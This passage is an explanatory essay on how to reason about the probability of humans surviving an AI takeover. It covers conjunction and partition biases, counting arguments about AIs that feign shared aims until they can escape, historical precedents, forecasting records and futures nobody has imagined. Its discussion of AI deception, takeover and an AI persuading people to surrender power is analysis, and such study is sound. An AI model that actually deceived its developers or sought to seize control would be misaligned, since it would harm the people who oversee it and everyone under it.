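| The superpowers suspend relations | 0.14% | Russia invades Poland | 0.47% |
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California | 3.1% |
| American oil consumption falls by 30 per cent | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.36% |

The added cause makes the event easier to imagine, and people mistake this for a higher probability. Stories about AI are full of such causes. Suppose that someone expects a human zoo to come about in five steps. An AI becomes able to take over, it does so, it is curious about people, it wants them alive rather than scanned, and it never loses interest. Let each step be 80 per cent likely if the earlier ones have happened. The probability of all five is then

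0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33,

so the zoo probably won't happen, even though every step is a good bet. If each step is 60 per cent likely, the answer is 8 per cent. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* suggests that people with a favourite futurist should count how many details that futurist adds to each prediction.

But dividing a forecast into steps can also make the answer too low. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president. Silver gave him about a 50 per cent chance at each stage, which made his overall chance 2 per cent. Trump won the nomination. A single surprise doesn't prove that the estimate was wrong, but a candidate who has survived three stages is probably stronger than people thought, so the chance of surviving the fourth should be higher than it looked at the start.

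Carlsmith's 2022 report on power-seeking AI has the same structure. It multiplies six probabilities, 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 per cent, to get about a 5 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070. Few people could say whether they thought a step was 40 or 50 per cent likely, but adding ten percentage points to each of the first five probabilities would raise the result to 12 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

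Tversky and Kahneman also warn that thinking in scenarios makes people underrate outcomes that can happen in many ways, each of them unlikely. Human survival under an AI may be such an outcome. The AI might care about people slightly, find them interesting, keep them in reserve or expect aliens to reward it. If each of these had an independent 10 per cent chance of saving humanity, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent, so it would be wrong to dismiss survival just because each route to it is unlikely.

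Thinking in whole numbers helps avoid the first mistake. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five per cent gave a higher answer to the second question. When the researchers instead asked how many men out of 100 fitted each description, only 25 per cent gave a higher number for the second. In the same way, someone could imagine 100 worlds in which an AI has taken over, then estimate how many still contain people and how many of those contain a zoo. This makes the answers consistent, but it can't show whether either number is right.

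### Long lists

People also give an outcome a higher probability when someone divides it into named parts. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors. Half estimated the chances of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave the last an average of 50 per cent. The other half saw a list that also named appendicitis and two other conditions. They gave these three and "none of the above" a total of 69 per cent, although together these covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the shorter list. Their estimate for gastroenteritis was 16 per cent, compared with 31 per cent in the first group.

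In another experiment, 52 doctors read about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each estimated the chance of only one outcome.

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives for one to ten years | 55% |
| Lives for more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

The doctors were comparing one definite outcome with a vague collection of alternatives, and they gave the definite one too much weight. When Redelmeier and colleagues asked medical students only whether the man would survive his hospital stay or die during it, the two averages added up to 99 per cent.

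The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has spent decades scoring experts' predictions, found a similar effect in politics. Companies pay consultants to help them imagine a wide range of futures, partly to reduce overconfidence. Tetlock tried this exercise with experts who were predicting whether Canada would break up. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, the experts' probabilities added up to 100 per cent at first, but to an average of 158 per cent after they considered detailed scenarios.

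The effect was greatest among the experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and are usually better forecasters than hedgehogs, who apply one big theory to everything. The foxes' probabilities added up to 209 per cent. Even when they had to rescale these to 100 per cent, their forecasts were no more accurate than the hedgehogs'. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2006), adds that the exercise made experts raise their probabilities for events that never happened. Hedgehogs were less affected because they refused to take odd possibilities seriously.

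A reader could easily give Tegmark's twelve futures probabilities that add up to more than 100 per cent. If the reader considers each future separately and gives it a modest 15 per cent, the total is 180 per cent. Rescaling the total to 100 per cent leaves each future with about 8.3 per cent, the same as an equal split made without reading the descriptions.

Fox and Clemen (2005) found in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* that even people who make sure their answers add up to 100 per cent tend to give each possibility a roughly equal share. People's answers also depend on how the question is worded. When asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week, people start from two possibilities and lean towards one-half, but when asked which day will be the hottest and whether it will be Sunday, they start from seven and lean towards one-seventh. *Revisiting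 Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a recent replication of this research, supports the effect but finds that it depends more on the circumstances than expected.

At least some people survive in nine of Tegmark's twelve futures, so giving each future the same probability would make survival 75 per cent likely. If we split the conquerors scenario into three, in which an AI uses biological weapons, overheats the planet or takes over all the farmland, the probability of survival falls to nine in fourteen, or 64 per cent, even though we have learned nothing new about AI.

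Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities at similar levels of detail, which is difficult with Tegmark's list. "Conquerors" covers almost any way an AI might kill everyone, while the protector god scenario requires an AI that wants people to be happy, concludes that they are happier when they feel in charge, and stays hidden. The list also leaves no share of the probability for futures that nobody has thought of.

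### Counting possible goals

Some people try to avoid storytelling by considering all the goals an AI might have. *Counting arguments in AI safety* sets out a common version of this approach. A superintelligence could have any of a vast range of goals, and those compatible with human survival fill "only a tiny corner" of that range. Unless training strongly favours those goals, the argument goes, the AI will probably end up with different ones.

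Training doesn't choose goals at random, so the fact that few possible goals mention living humans doesn't establish how likely an AI is to have one that does. Thorstad's objection to Turner's count of outcomes applies here too.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) criticises a closely related argument, that training will probably produce AIs that pretend to share their makers' aims until they can escape. It shows that the same reasoning gives a false answer about a simple neural network. Researchers trained the network to add pairs of four-digit numbers, using only 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. There are astronomically many ways to fill in the remaining answers, and nearly all of them are mostly wrong. The counting argument therefore implies that the network will fail on new sums, but networks trained in this way do learn to add.

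Belrose and Pope use an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues to show that networks can represent the bad solutions. The researchers deliberately trained networks to do badly on new data. These networks got almost everything right on the training data but did no better than chance on anything else. Many had settings very similar to those of good networks, yet ordinary training avoided the bad settings.

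This shows that counting possible goals is a poor way to predict what training will produce, but it doesn't show that training will produce an AI whose goals include keeping humans alive. Every example of addition supports the one correct rule, but an AI that learns from human approval gets examples that fit both caring about people and merely appearing to. Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed how this can go wrong in a video game where a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. Their AI learned to run to the right, and when they moved the coin, the AI often ran past it. Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made this much less common, which suggests a remedy. But that remedy isn't yet available for AI takeover, because nobody can train an AI on examples in which it has taken over the world.

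Estimating a probability by counting possibilities also requires deciding which ones are equally likely. Coin makers ensure that both sides come up equally often, but nobody has done this for the possible goals of an AI. Belrose and Pope point out that one can make anything 50 per cent likely by counting only two possibilities, that it happens and that it doesn't.

Finer divisions don't solve the problem. Suppose we know only that an AI will spend some share of its resources on humans, and that humans will survive if that share is more than a billionth. We could be impartial about the share in at least two ways.

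| What we treat as equally likely | Chance that people survive |
|---|---|
| Every share from nothing to everything | 99.9999999% |
| Every power of ten from 10⁻³⁰ to 1 | 30% |

Suppose people survive if an AI leaves them more than a billionth of everything. If every share from zero to one is equally likely, survival is almost certain, because only a billionth of the range is too small. If instead the share is a power of ten, with every exponent from −30 to 0 equally likely, the chance of survival is 30 per cent, because the exponent must be above −9. The second method looks more sensible, since the first implies that an AI would on average give humans half of everything. But its result depends on where the scale stops, and nothing in the problem sets that limit at 10⁻³⁰. If the scale went down to 10⁻⁹⁰, the chance of survival would be 10 per cent. Choosing a scale requires knowing how training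 shapes an AI's motives, and anyone who knew that could estimate the chance of survival without either method.

### Which precedent?

No AI has ever taken over the world, so people who start from a reference class of similar cases have only loose comparisons to choose from.

| Precedent | What happened to the weaker side | How an AI might differ |
|---|---|---|
| The Spanish conquest of Mexico | The native population fell by perhaps 90 per cent in a century, mostly through disease | The Spanish wanted workers and converts |
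| The Norman conquest of England | Most people survived, under new lords | The Normans needed peasants to farm their estates |
| The domestication of cattle | There are about 1.5 billion cattle, but their wild ancestor, the aurochs, died out in 1627 | Farmers had no better way to get milk and beef |
| The spread of humans into North America | About 70 per cent of the genera of large mammals died out, perhaps partly because of the climate | Hunters wanted meat and could not see the overall effect |
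| Military coups | Usually few deaths, and roughly half of attempts fail | Coup leaders want a country to rule |

The forecast depends on which precedent a forecaster starts from. Someone who starts from coups will expect nearly everyone to live, while someone who starts from mammoths will expect extinction. Someone who starts from cattle might expect humans to multiply under an AI but change until they were hardly the same animal. The answer can also vary a lot within one kind of precedent. Africa, for example, lost only about a fifth of its genera of large mammals, possibly because they had evolved alongside humans and learned to fear them.

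Freitas-Groff calls this problem "reference-class tennis", because each side of an argument can keep answering with a different precedent. He thinks comparing precedents is still useful, since some are more plausible than others and people can see which ones a high or low estimate requires. Even so, the estimates he draws from precedents for the chance of human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, and his summary of the precedents doesn't include conquests or coups.

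People also interpret the same precedent differently. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found that experts strongly committed to a general theory of history were more likely to reject the idea that events they had already explained could easily have gone another way. One historian may think Spain was bound to conquer Mexico, while another may think Hernán Cortés was lucky to find so many local allies. They would draw different lessons about AI from the same war.

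In the precedents where most of the weaker side lived, they lived because the winners needed them. A superintelligence with enough robots would not need people, so the most reassuring precedents are poor guides to what it would do. The mammoths aren't a good guide either, because the people who hunted them had to find their food on Earth, while a superintelligence could get resources from asteroids.

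### The record of AI forecasts

For a long time, most of the famous forecasts about AI were too optimistic. In 2014 Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh reviewed five well-known predictions in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. The oldest came from the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name. They thought ten carefully chosen scientists could make a significant advance in one summer towards machines that use language and form concepts. Volunteers also checked the predictions the inventor Ray Kurzweil had made in 1999 for 2009. They judged fewer than half correct, while Kurzweil put the figure at 86 per cent.

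Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' predictions were much like everybody else's. That range is convenient for forecasters because it is close enough to attract interest and far enough away that few people will check.

More recently, many forecasters have underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) how likely AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave it a 2.3 per cent chance and the experts 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did it in July 2025. When the institute scored the tournament that year, it found no clear link between the accuracy of people's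 near-term forecasts and how likely they thought human extinction was, so neither optimists nor pessimists can claim that the better forecasters agree with them.

Not everyone now underestimates AI. A self-assessment of *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025, made early in 2026, found that progress on measurable things had been about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario, though most of the more qualitative predictions were roughly on track.

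All these scores are for forecasts of what AI will be able to do and when. Someone could correctly predict AI's results in every mathematics competition and still have no idea whether a superintelligence would keep humans alive, since that depends on its motives. Forecasts over longer periods have a mixed record even on familiar subjects. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored judgements from 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. The researchers deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, which AI does not.

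*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that Soares and Yudkowsky never present a theory that data could prove wrong. Nobody will be around to score a correct forecast of extinction, but people can test some of the claims it rests on. For example, they can check whether an AI's concern for weaker beings survives as developers train it for longer on tasks where that concern is a handicap. Such results would narrow the range of reasonable estimates, though extending them from a weaker AI to one that holds all power would still be a guess.

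### Predicting the winner

A novice who plays the world chess champion can't foresee the champion's moves. If the novice could, the novice would play just as well. But the novice can predict the result with great confidence. Under the standard rating system, a player whose rating is *d* points lower than the opponent's can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

points per game, where a win counts as one and a draw as a half. If the novice has a rating of 800 and the champion 2,800, that is about one point in 100,000 games.

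Yudkowsky has long used this comparison to argue that people can expect a superintelligence to defeat them without knowing how it would do so. Someone who feels safe because nobody can supply the exact plan is like a novice who feels safe because no spectator can predict the champion's twentieth move. The comparison also shows why a flaw in one takeover story is little comfort, because a novice who finds a defence against one line of attack will lose to another.

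The reasoning applies to AI only if humans and the AI are opponents, since a champion who is giving a lesson may let the novice win. The outcome must also depend on skill. Nobody can beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, and a chess champion with only a king will lose to a moderately competent player who also has a queen. An AI confined to a few computers that people can switch off might be in a similarly weak position, however clever it is. Its greater ability would matter much more once it controlled factories, weapons and power stations.

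Even then, the comparison supports a prediction about who would be in control, not about how the winner would treat the loser. Unlike a chess champion's goal of checkmate, a future AI's goals for humans are unknown, and greater ability would only make it better at achieving them. An assumption about its motives would allow a firmer prediction. For example, an AI with no reason to stop doubling its industry on Earth would eventually overheat the planet, whatever its factories were making.

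## How should one reason about futures no one has imagined?

Someone who assigns probabilities to a list of futures could avoid every error of judgement described so far and still go badly wrong, if the future that happens isn't on the list. Amadori and colleagues, for example, sort expert opinion into three groups. Some experts expect whoever first builds superintelligence to dominate everyone else, some expect humanity to lose control of it, and some expect AI to take over much of people's work without remaking civilisation. This is a fair summary of what experts believe, but someone who divided 100 per cent among the three would leave no probability for an AI that flies off into space and never returns.

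In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, estimated how long the Sun could keep the Earth habitable. Chemical burning would have lasted only about 3,000 years, so he ruled it out and concluded that the heat came from matter falling together under gravity. On that basis, he wrote, people could not expect sunlight for many million years longer, unless "sources now unknown to us are prepared in the great storehouse of creation". Nuclear fusion, which nobody had thought of, was such a source, and it should keep the Sun shining for about another five billion years.

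### Theories nobody had thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists are often in Kelvin's position. They support a theory by ruling out its rivals, which works only if they have thought of all the serious ones. Konstantinou (2022) notes in *Kyle Stanford, “The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives”* that the physicist Pierre Duhem had the same worry and asked whether anyone would dare to assert "that no other hypothesis is imaginable".

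*Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, Stanford's article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of children who play violent video games a lot and may also fight more in the playground. The games might make them aggressive, or aggressive children might like the games. Researchers who disproved the second explanation might accept the first, but bullying or neglect could be causing both behaviors.

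Stanford's main evidence is historical. In 1868 Darwin proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. Stanford argues that Darwin never considered that parents and children might resemble each other because both grew from the same hereditary material. According to *P. Kyle Stanford, Exceeding Our Grasp*, a review of Stanford's book, the theories that past scientists missed fitted the evidence of the day about as well as the ones they held. Stanford infers that today's scientists are probably missing some too.

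One objection is that scientists as a group may think of alternatives that an individual scientist misses. Darwin missed the idea of shared hereditary material, but his cousin Francis Galton thought of it within a decade. Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, finds two replies to this objection inadequate, and adds that Stanford gives no evidence of plausible rivals to currently accepted theories. Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, argues that the chance of an undiscovered rival depends on social and historical facts, such as how scientists organise their work and how much time has passed.

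These replies are much less reassuring about AI. Few people have written in any detail about life under a superintelligence, most of them have read each other, and many of the detailed scenarios are only a few years old, so we should expect large gaps in the range of futures imagined so far.

But forecasters have one advantage over Kelvin, because "humans survive or they don't" covers every possibility, whereas "the Sun burns or it contracts" did not. Stanford's argument therefore applies mainly to an AI's possible reasons for sparing people and its possible ways of harming them. Someone is relying on a list that may be incomplete if they expect extinction because an AI wouldn't love, study, store or trade humans, or if they expect survival because they have found a flaw in every takeover story they have read.

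### Vinge's limit on prediction

Vinge's 1993 paper gives another reason to expect gaps in the list. The people writing it are less intelligent than the minds they are trying to describe. Vinge thought that existing models of the world would stop working once superhuman intelligence arrived, and that science fiction writers had already run into "an opaque wall across the future". When he himself tried to write a story about a human with vastly amplified intelligence, the magazine editor John W. Campbell replied, "Sorry, you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

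The strong form of Vinge's claim is that nobody can know anything about what happens after that point. If so, reassurances would be as unfounded as warnings, and nobody could even know that the future would be strange. Vinge didn't write as if he believed this, since the same paper discusses several things that might happen to humans. The weak form, that nobody can know the details, is much more plausible. It still allows some predictions, just as a chess novice can be confident of losing to a champion without knowing which moves will be played.

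Some predictions don't depend on how an AI thinks. Unless present physics is badly wrong, no mind can travel faster than light or run factories without giving off heat. Kelvin's mistake about the Sun's age suggests how far to trust such limits. He was right that the Sun couldn't create energy from nothing, but he didn't know that fusion could supply it. Similarly, it is safer to predict that an AI will need energy than that it will need the Earth's sunlight. Predicting what it will want to do with people is less safe than either.

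### Setting aside a share

A forecaster can allow for an incomplete list of outcomes by adding a catch-all, a probability set aside for outcomes no one has listed. Suppose a forecaster lists three outcomes of an AI takeover and then decides there is a 40 per cent chance of something else. The original three now share 60 per cent. If their relative odds stay the same, each keeps six-tenths of its earlier probability.

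| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The AI kills everyone | 50% | 30% |
| The AI keeps some people under its control | 30% | 18% |
| The AI leaves people alone | 20% | 12% |
| Something nobody has listed | 0% | 40% |

Before the change, people had a 50 per cent chance of surviving. Now the chance could be from 30 per cent, if they die in every unlisted future, to 70 per cent, if they survive in all of them. To give a single figure, the forecaster has to judge how likely people are to survive in futures nobody has described.

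The relative odds may not stay the same either. The philosophers Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson argue in *Beyond Uncertainty* that no general rule requires them to when someone thinks of a new possibility. They expect the odds between two old possibilities to stay fixed only if the discovery is irrelevant to both. Suppose the forecaster hears for the first time that an AI might scan people's brains and sell the scans to aliens. This adds a new outcome, but it also gives the AI less reason to keep people alive, so the second row of the table should lose a larger share of its probability than the first.

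It is also hard to use evidence to adjust the catch-all. Evidence normally favours the possibilities that made it most likely. Imagine an experiment in which AI models give up something they want in order to protect people. The forecaster thinks this result was 20 per cent likely if AI will one day kill everyone, 50 per cent likely if it will keep some people, and 80 per cent likely if it will leave them alone. If the result was *ℓ* likely given some unlisted future, the new probability of the catch-all is

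0.4*ℓ* / (0.4*ℓ* + 0.30 × 0.2 + 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.12 × 0.8) = 0.4*ℓ* / (0.4*ℓ* + 0.246).

The catch-all falls from 40 to 14 per cent if *ℓ* is 10 per cent, and rises to 59 per cent if *ℓ* is 90 per cent. Nobody can say what *ℓ* is without knowing what the unlisted futures are. The experiment still changes the odds among the three listed outcomes, and killing everyone goes from the most likely to the least likely.

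Statisticians can sometimes estimate the chance that the next thing they observe will be of a kind they haven't seen. In 1953 I. J. Good published a method for this, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and ten of them belong to species caught only once, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 10 per cent. But the method assumes that each catch is a random draw from the same population. Scenarios don't meet this assumption, because writers borrow them from each other and the real future isn't drawn at random from their books. A steady supply of new scenarios is still a reason to assign more probability to futures no one has imagined, though it doesn't determine how much more.

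### Deciding under unawareness

Steele and Stefánsson count someone as aware of a possibility only if they could take it into account in a decision without further research or reflection. In the 1920s, Australians released a moth to eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. The moth destroyed the cactus, but a decision maker who considered only whether it would eat the cactus would have overlooked the chance that it would also attack native plants. Australia was less lucky in 1935 with the cane toad, which was introduced to eat beetles in sugar plantations but poisoned native predators.

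Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anyone can form a clear idea of every possibility they have missed. But people can suspect that they have missed something important, especially about a new technology, and can judge whether it is likely to be good or bad. The book's main example is a plan to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Suppose that spraying is worth 10 units on average in the futures a government has considered, compared with 0 for not spraying, and that the government gives a 20 per cent chance to something unforeseen. Spraying is then worth

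0.8 × 10 + 0.2*x*,

where *x* is its average value in the unforeseen cases. The government should refuse if *x* is below −40, even though spraying looks good in every future it can describe. It might have grounds for such a low figure, since major new technologies have often disrupted nature and society in ways nobody foresaw. A government deciding whether to allow companies to build superintelligence could reason in the same way.

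### Do the unknowns cancel out?

Unawareness may be a much bigger problem for people who want to improve the whole future, across all places and times. In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) argues that it leaves them with no reason based on that goal to prefer any action to any other. To prefer an action on that basis, they would have to expect that an ideal version of themselves, able to add up all its possible consequences, would prefer it too. But those consequences may include what superintelligences do across many galaxies, which people understand too vaguely to form that expectation.

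One of DiGiovanni's examples is research on keeping AI under control. The figures are rough guesses on an arbitrary scale of value.

| Who shapes the future | Effect of the research on its probability | Value, first guess | Value, second guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | −2 points | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Benevolent humans | +1 point | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Malevolent humans | +0.1 points | −0.2 | −0.2 |
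| Anything else | +0.9 points | 0 | 0 |
| Overall effect of the research | | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |

The research works as intended in both cases. It is beneficial under the first guess and harmful under the second because the guesses differ about how well even kind humans would use the galaxies. DiGiovanni thinks it would be arbitrary to choose between such guesses or average them.

A common reply is that unknown effects roughly cancel out. Any action may change who is born over the next thousand years, and so cause some future disaster. The philosopher William MacAskill answers that it might equally prevent one, so people can focus on the effects they can estimate. DiGiovanni objects that not knowing whether the unknown effects are good or bad overall doesn't mean they cancel out. For example, someone campaigning for the welfare of AI systems might realise that the campaign could help a misaligned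 AI win public sympathy. This should affect what they believe about the consequences they haven't thought of, and there is no reason why these changes in belief should cancel exactly.

MacAskill's answer seems right when there is no reason to expect the unknown effects to lean either way, as when someone chooses between two buses. The choice between building and delaying superintelligence is different, because there are serious reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. But that doesn't show that every judgement about it is arbitrary. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026) argues that careful investigation can lead to a reasonable view even on a very hard question. DiGiovanni accepts that much better evidence might one day settle some comparisons, so the disagreement is mainly about whether present evidence is good enough.

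The argument has less force for someone who mainly wants people alive today to survive, because that person doesn't have to compare a galaxy run by humans with one run by machines. DiGiovanni also accepts that honesty, compassion and other values can guide people who can't estimate their effect on the universe. But even someone focused on survival can find it hard to tell what helps. Safety research might protect people directly but also make companies confident enough to build more dangerous systems.

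### Would surprises be good for humans?

Humans could survive for a reason nobody has thought of, but Soares and Yudkowsky's argument suggests that futures stranger than the ones people have imagined are unlikely to be better. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that people will flourish under a superintelligence only if the outcome it most prefers, among those it can reach, includes flourishing people. They call this a narrow target and think that barely missing it would probably be catastrophic. An AI with every human value except a liking for novelty might make people repeat the same "best" day forever. Another might put everyone's uploaded minds into a simulated world and leave them alone, until the first person to master that world became its permanent dictator.

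Critics can reply that counting arguments assume what they need to prove, because training doesn't choose an AI's goals at random. Soares and Yudkowsky would answer that nobody knows how to train an AI to have the goals its developers intend. That may be true, but the number of unintended goals an AI could have isn't evidence for it.

An AI could also miss the target without killing everyone. Soares and Yudkowsky list seven ways an AI's slight care for people could go wrong, and in four of them people clearly go on living, though often badly. Because people are already alive, some surprises would save them just by stopping the AI from doing what everyone expected. For example, the AI might break down, lose interest in growth or leave.

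Whether the unlisted futures give reason for hope also depends on how likely survival seemed before they were considered. The table keeps the catch-all category for these futures at 40 per cent.

| Chance of survival in the listed futures | Overall, if people survive 20% of unlisted futures | Overall, if they survive 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | 23% |
| 50% | 38% | 50% |
| 95% | 65% | 77% |

If Soares and Yudkowsky are right that most surprises would be bad, and that four in five would kill everyone, someone who gave humans a 5 per cent chance of survival across the listed futures should become slightly more hopeful. Someone who gave them 95 per cent should become much more worried. These adjustments apply only if the original estimates left out surprises. Steele and Stefánsson argue that people's present probabilities should already equal the average of what they expect to believe once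 they know more. A forecaster who expects to become more pessimistic after hearing about the missing futures should therefore lower their estimate of survival now.

The past is a poor guide to how often surprises cause human extinction. Humanity has survived every surprise so far, but if one had killed everyone, no one would be left to record it.

### Choosing without a full list

The economist G. L. S. Shackle proposed a measure of uncertainty that doesn't require a complete list of possible outcomes. People rate how surprised they would be by each outcome, and the ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total, so they can add a new outcome without changing the other ratings. A forecaster could say that neither extinction nor a human zoo would be surprising, without dividing 100 per cent between them. But such ratings don't show how much a government should give up to avoid either one, because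 two unsurprising outcomes may have very different probabilities.

Planners can also try to cover a range of futures without describing each one. In scenario planning, they pick the few factors that matter most and consider the extremes of each. For greenhouse gas emissions, these have included population growth and the speed and direction of technical change. For an AI takeover, the factors might be how much the AI wants from the Earth and how much it cares about people. A plan that works in all four combinations of extremes may also work in many futures nobody has described, unless an important factor is missing. Iceland's decision makers made a good choice when the country built its first hydroelectric plant in 1904, but they were lucky, because they hadn't considered the climate, which is now one of the best reasons for preferring water power to coal.

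DiGiovanni suggests testing forecasting methods in fields that differ in how often people have discovered major oversights, to find out which methods work best when oversights are common. This could improve forecasts about AI, though no existing field includes anything like a superintelligence.

Another approach is to keep choices reversible to preserve option value, which might also lead an AI to keep humans. Governments can end a pause in AI development that turns out to be a mistake, but they can't undo a takeover. Steele and Stefánsson argue that it is usually irrational to give something up to stop one's future self from acting on a better understanding. They make an exception when something other than learning, such as a mind-altering drug, will change that self. Years of conversation with a very persuasive AI might be another exception. A country that expected AI to talk its citizens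 into surrendering power could reasonably ban such a surrender now and make the ban hard to repeal.

But waiting can also lead to deaths, and people can't always tell which choices are reversible. Around 1930, chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as a safe replacement for the poisonous gases then used in refrigerators. The choice could have seemed reversible, since manufacturers were free to switch back. In 1974, two chemists warned that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers eventually switched to other gases, but some of the CFCs already released will stay in the air for about a century.
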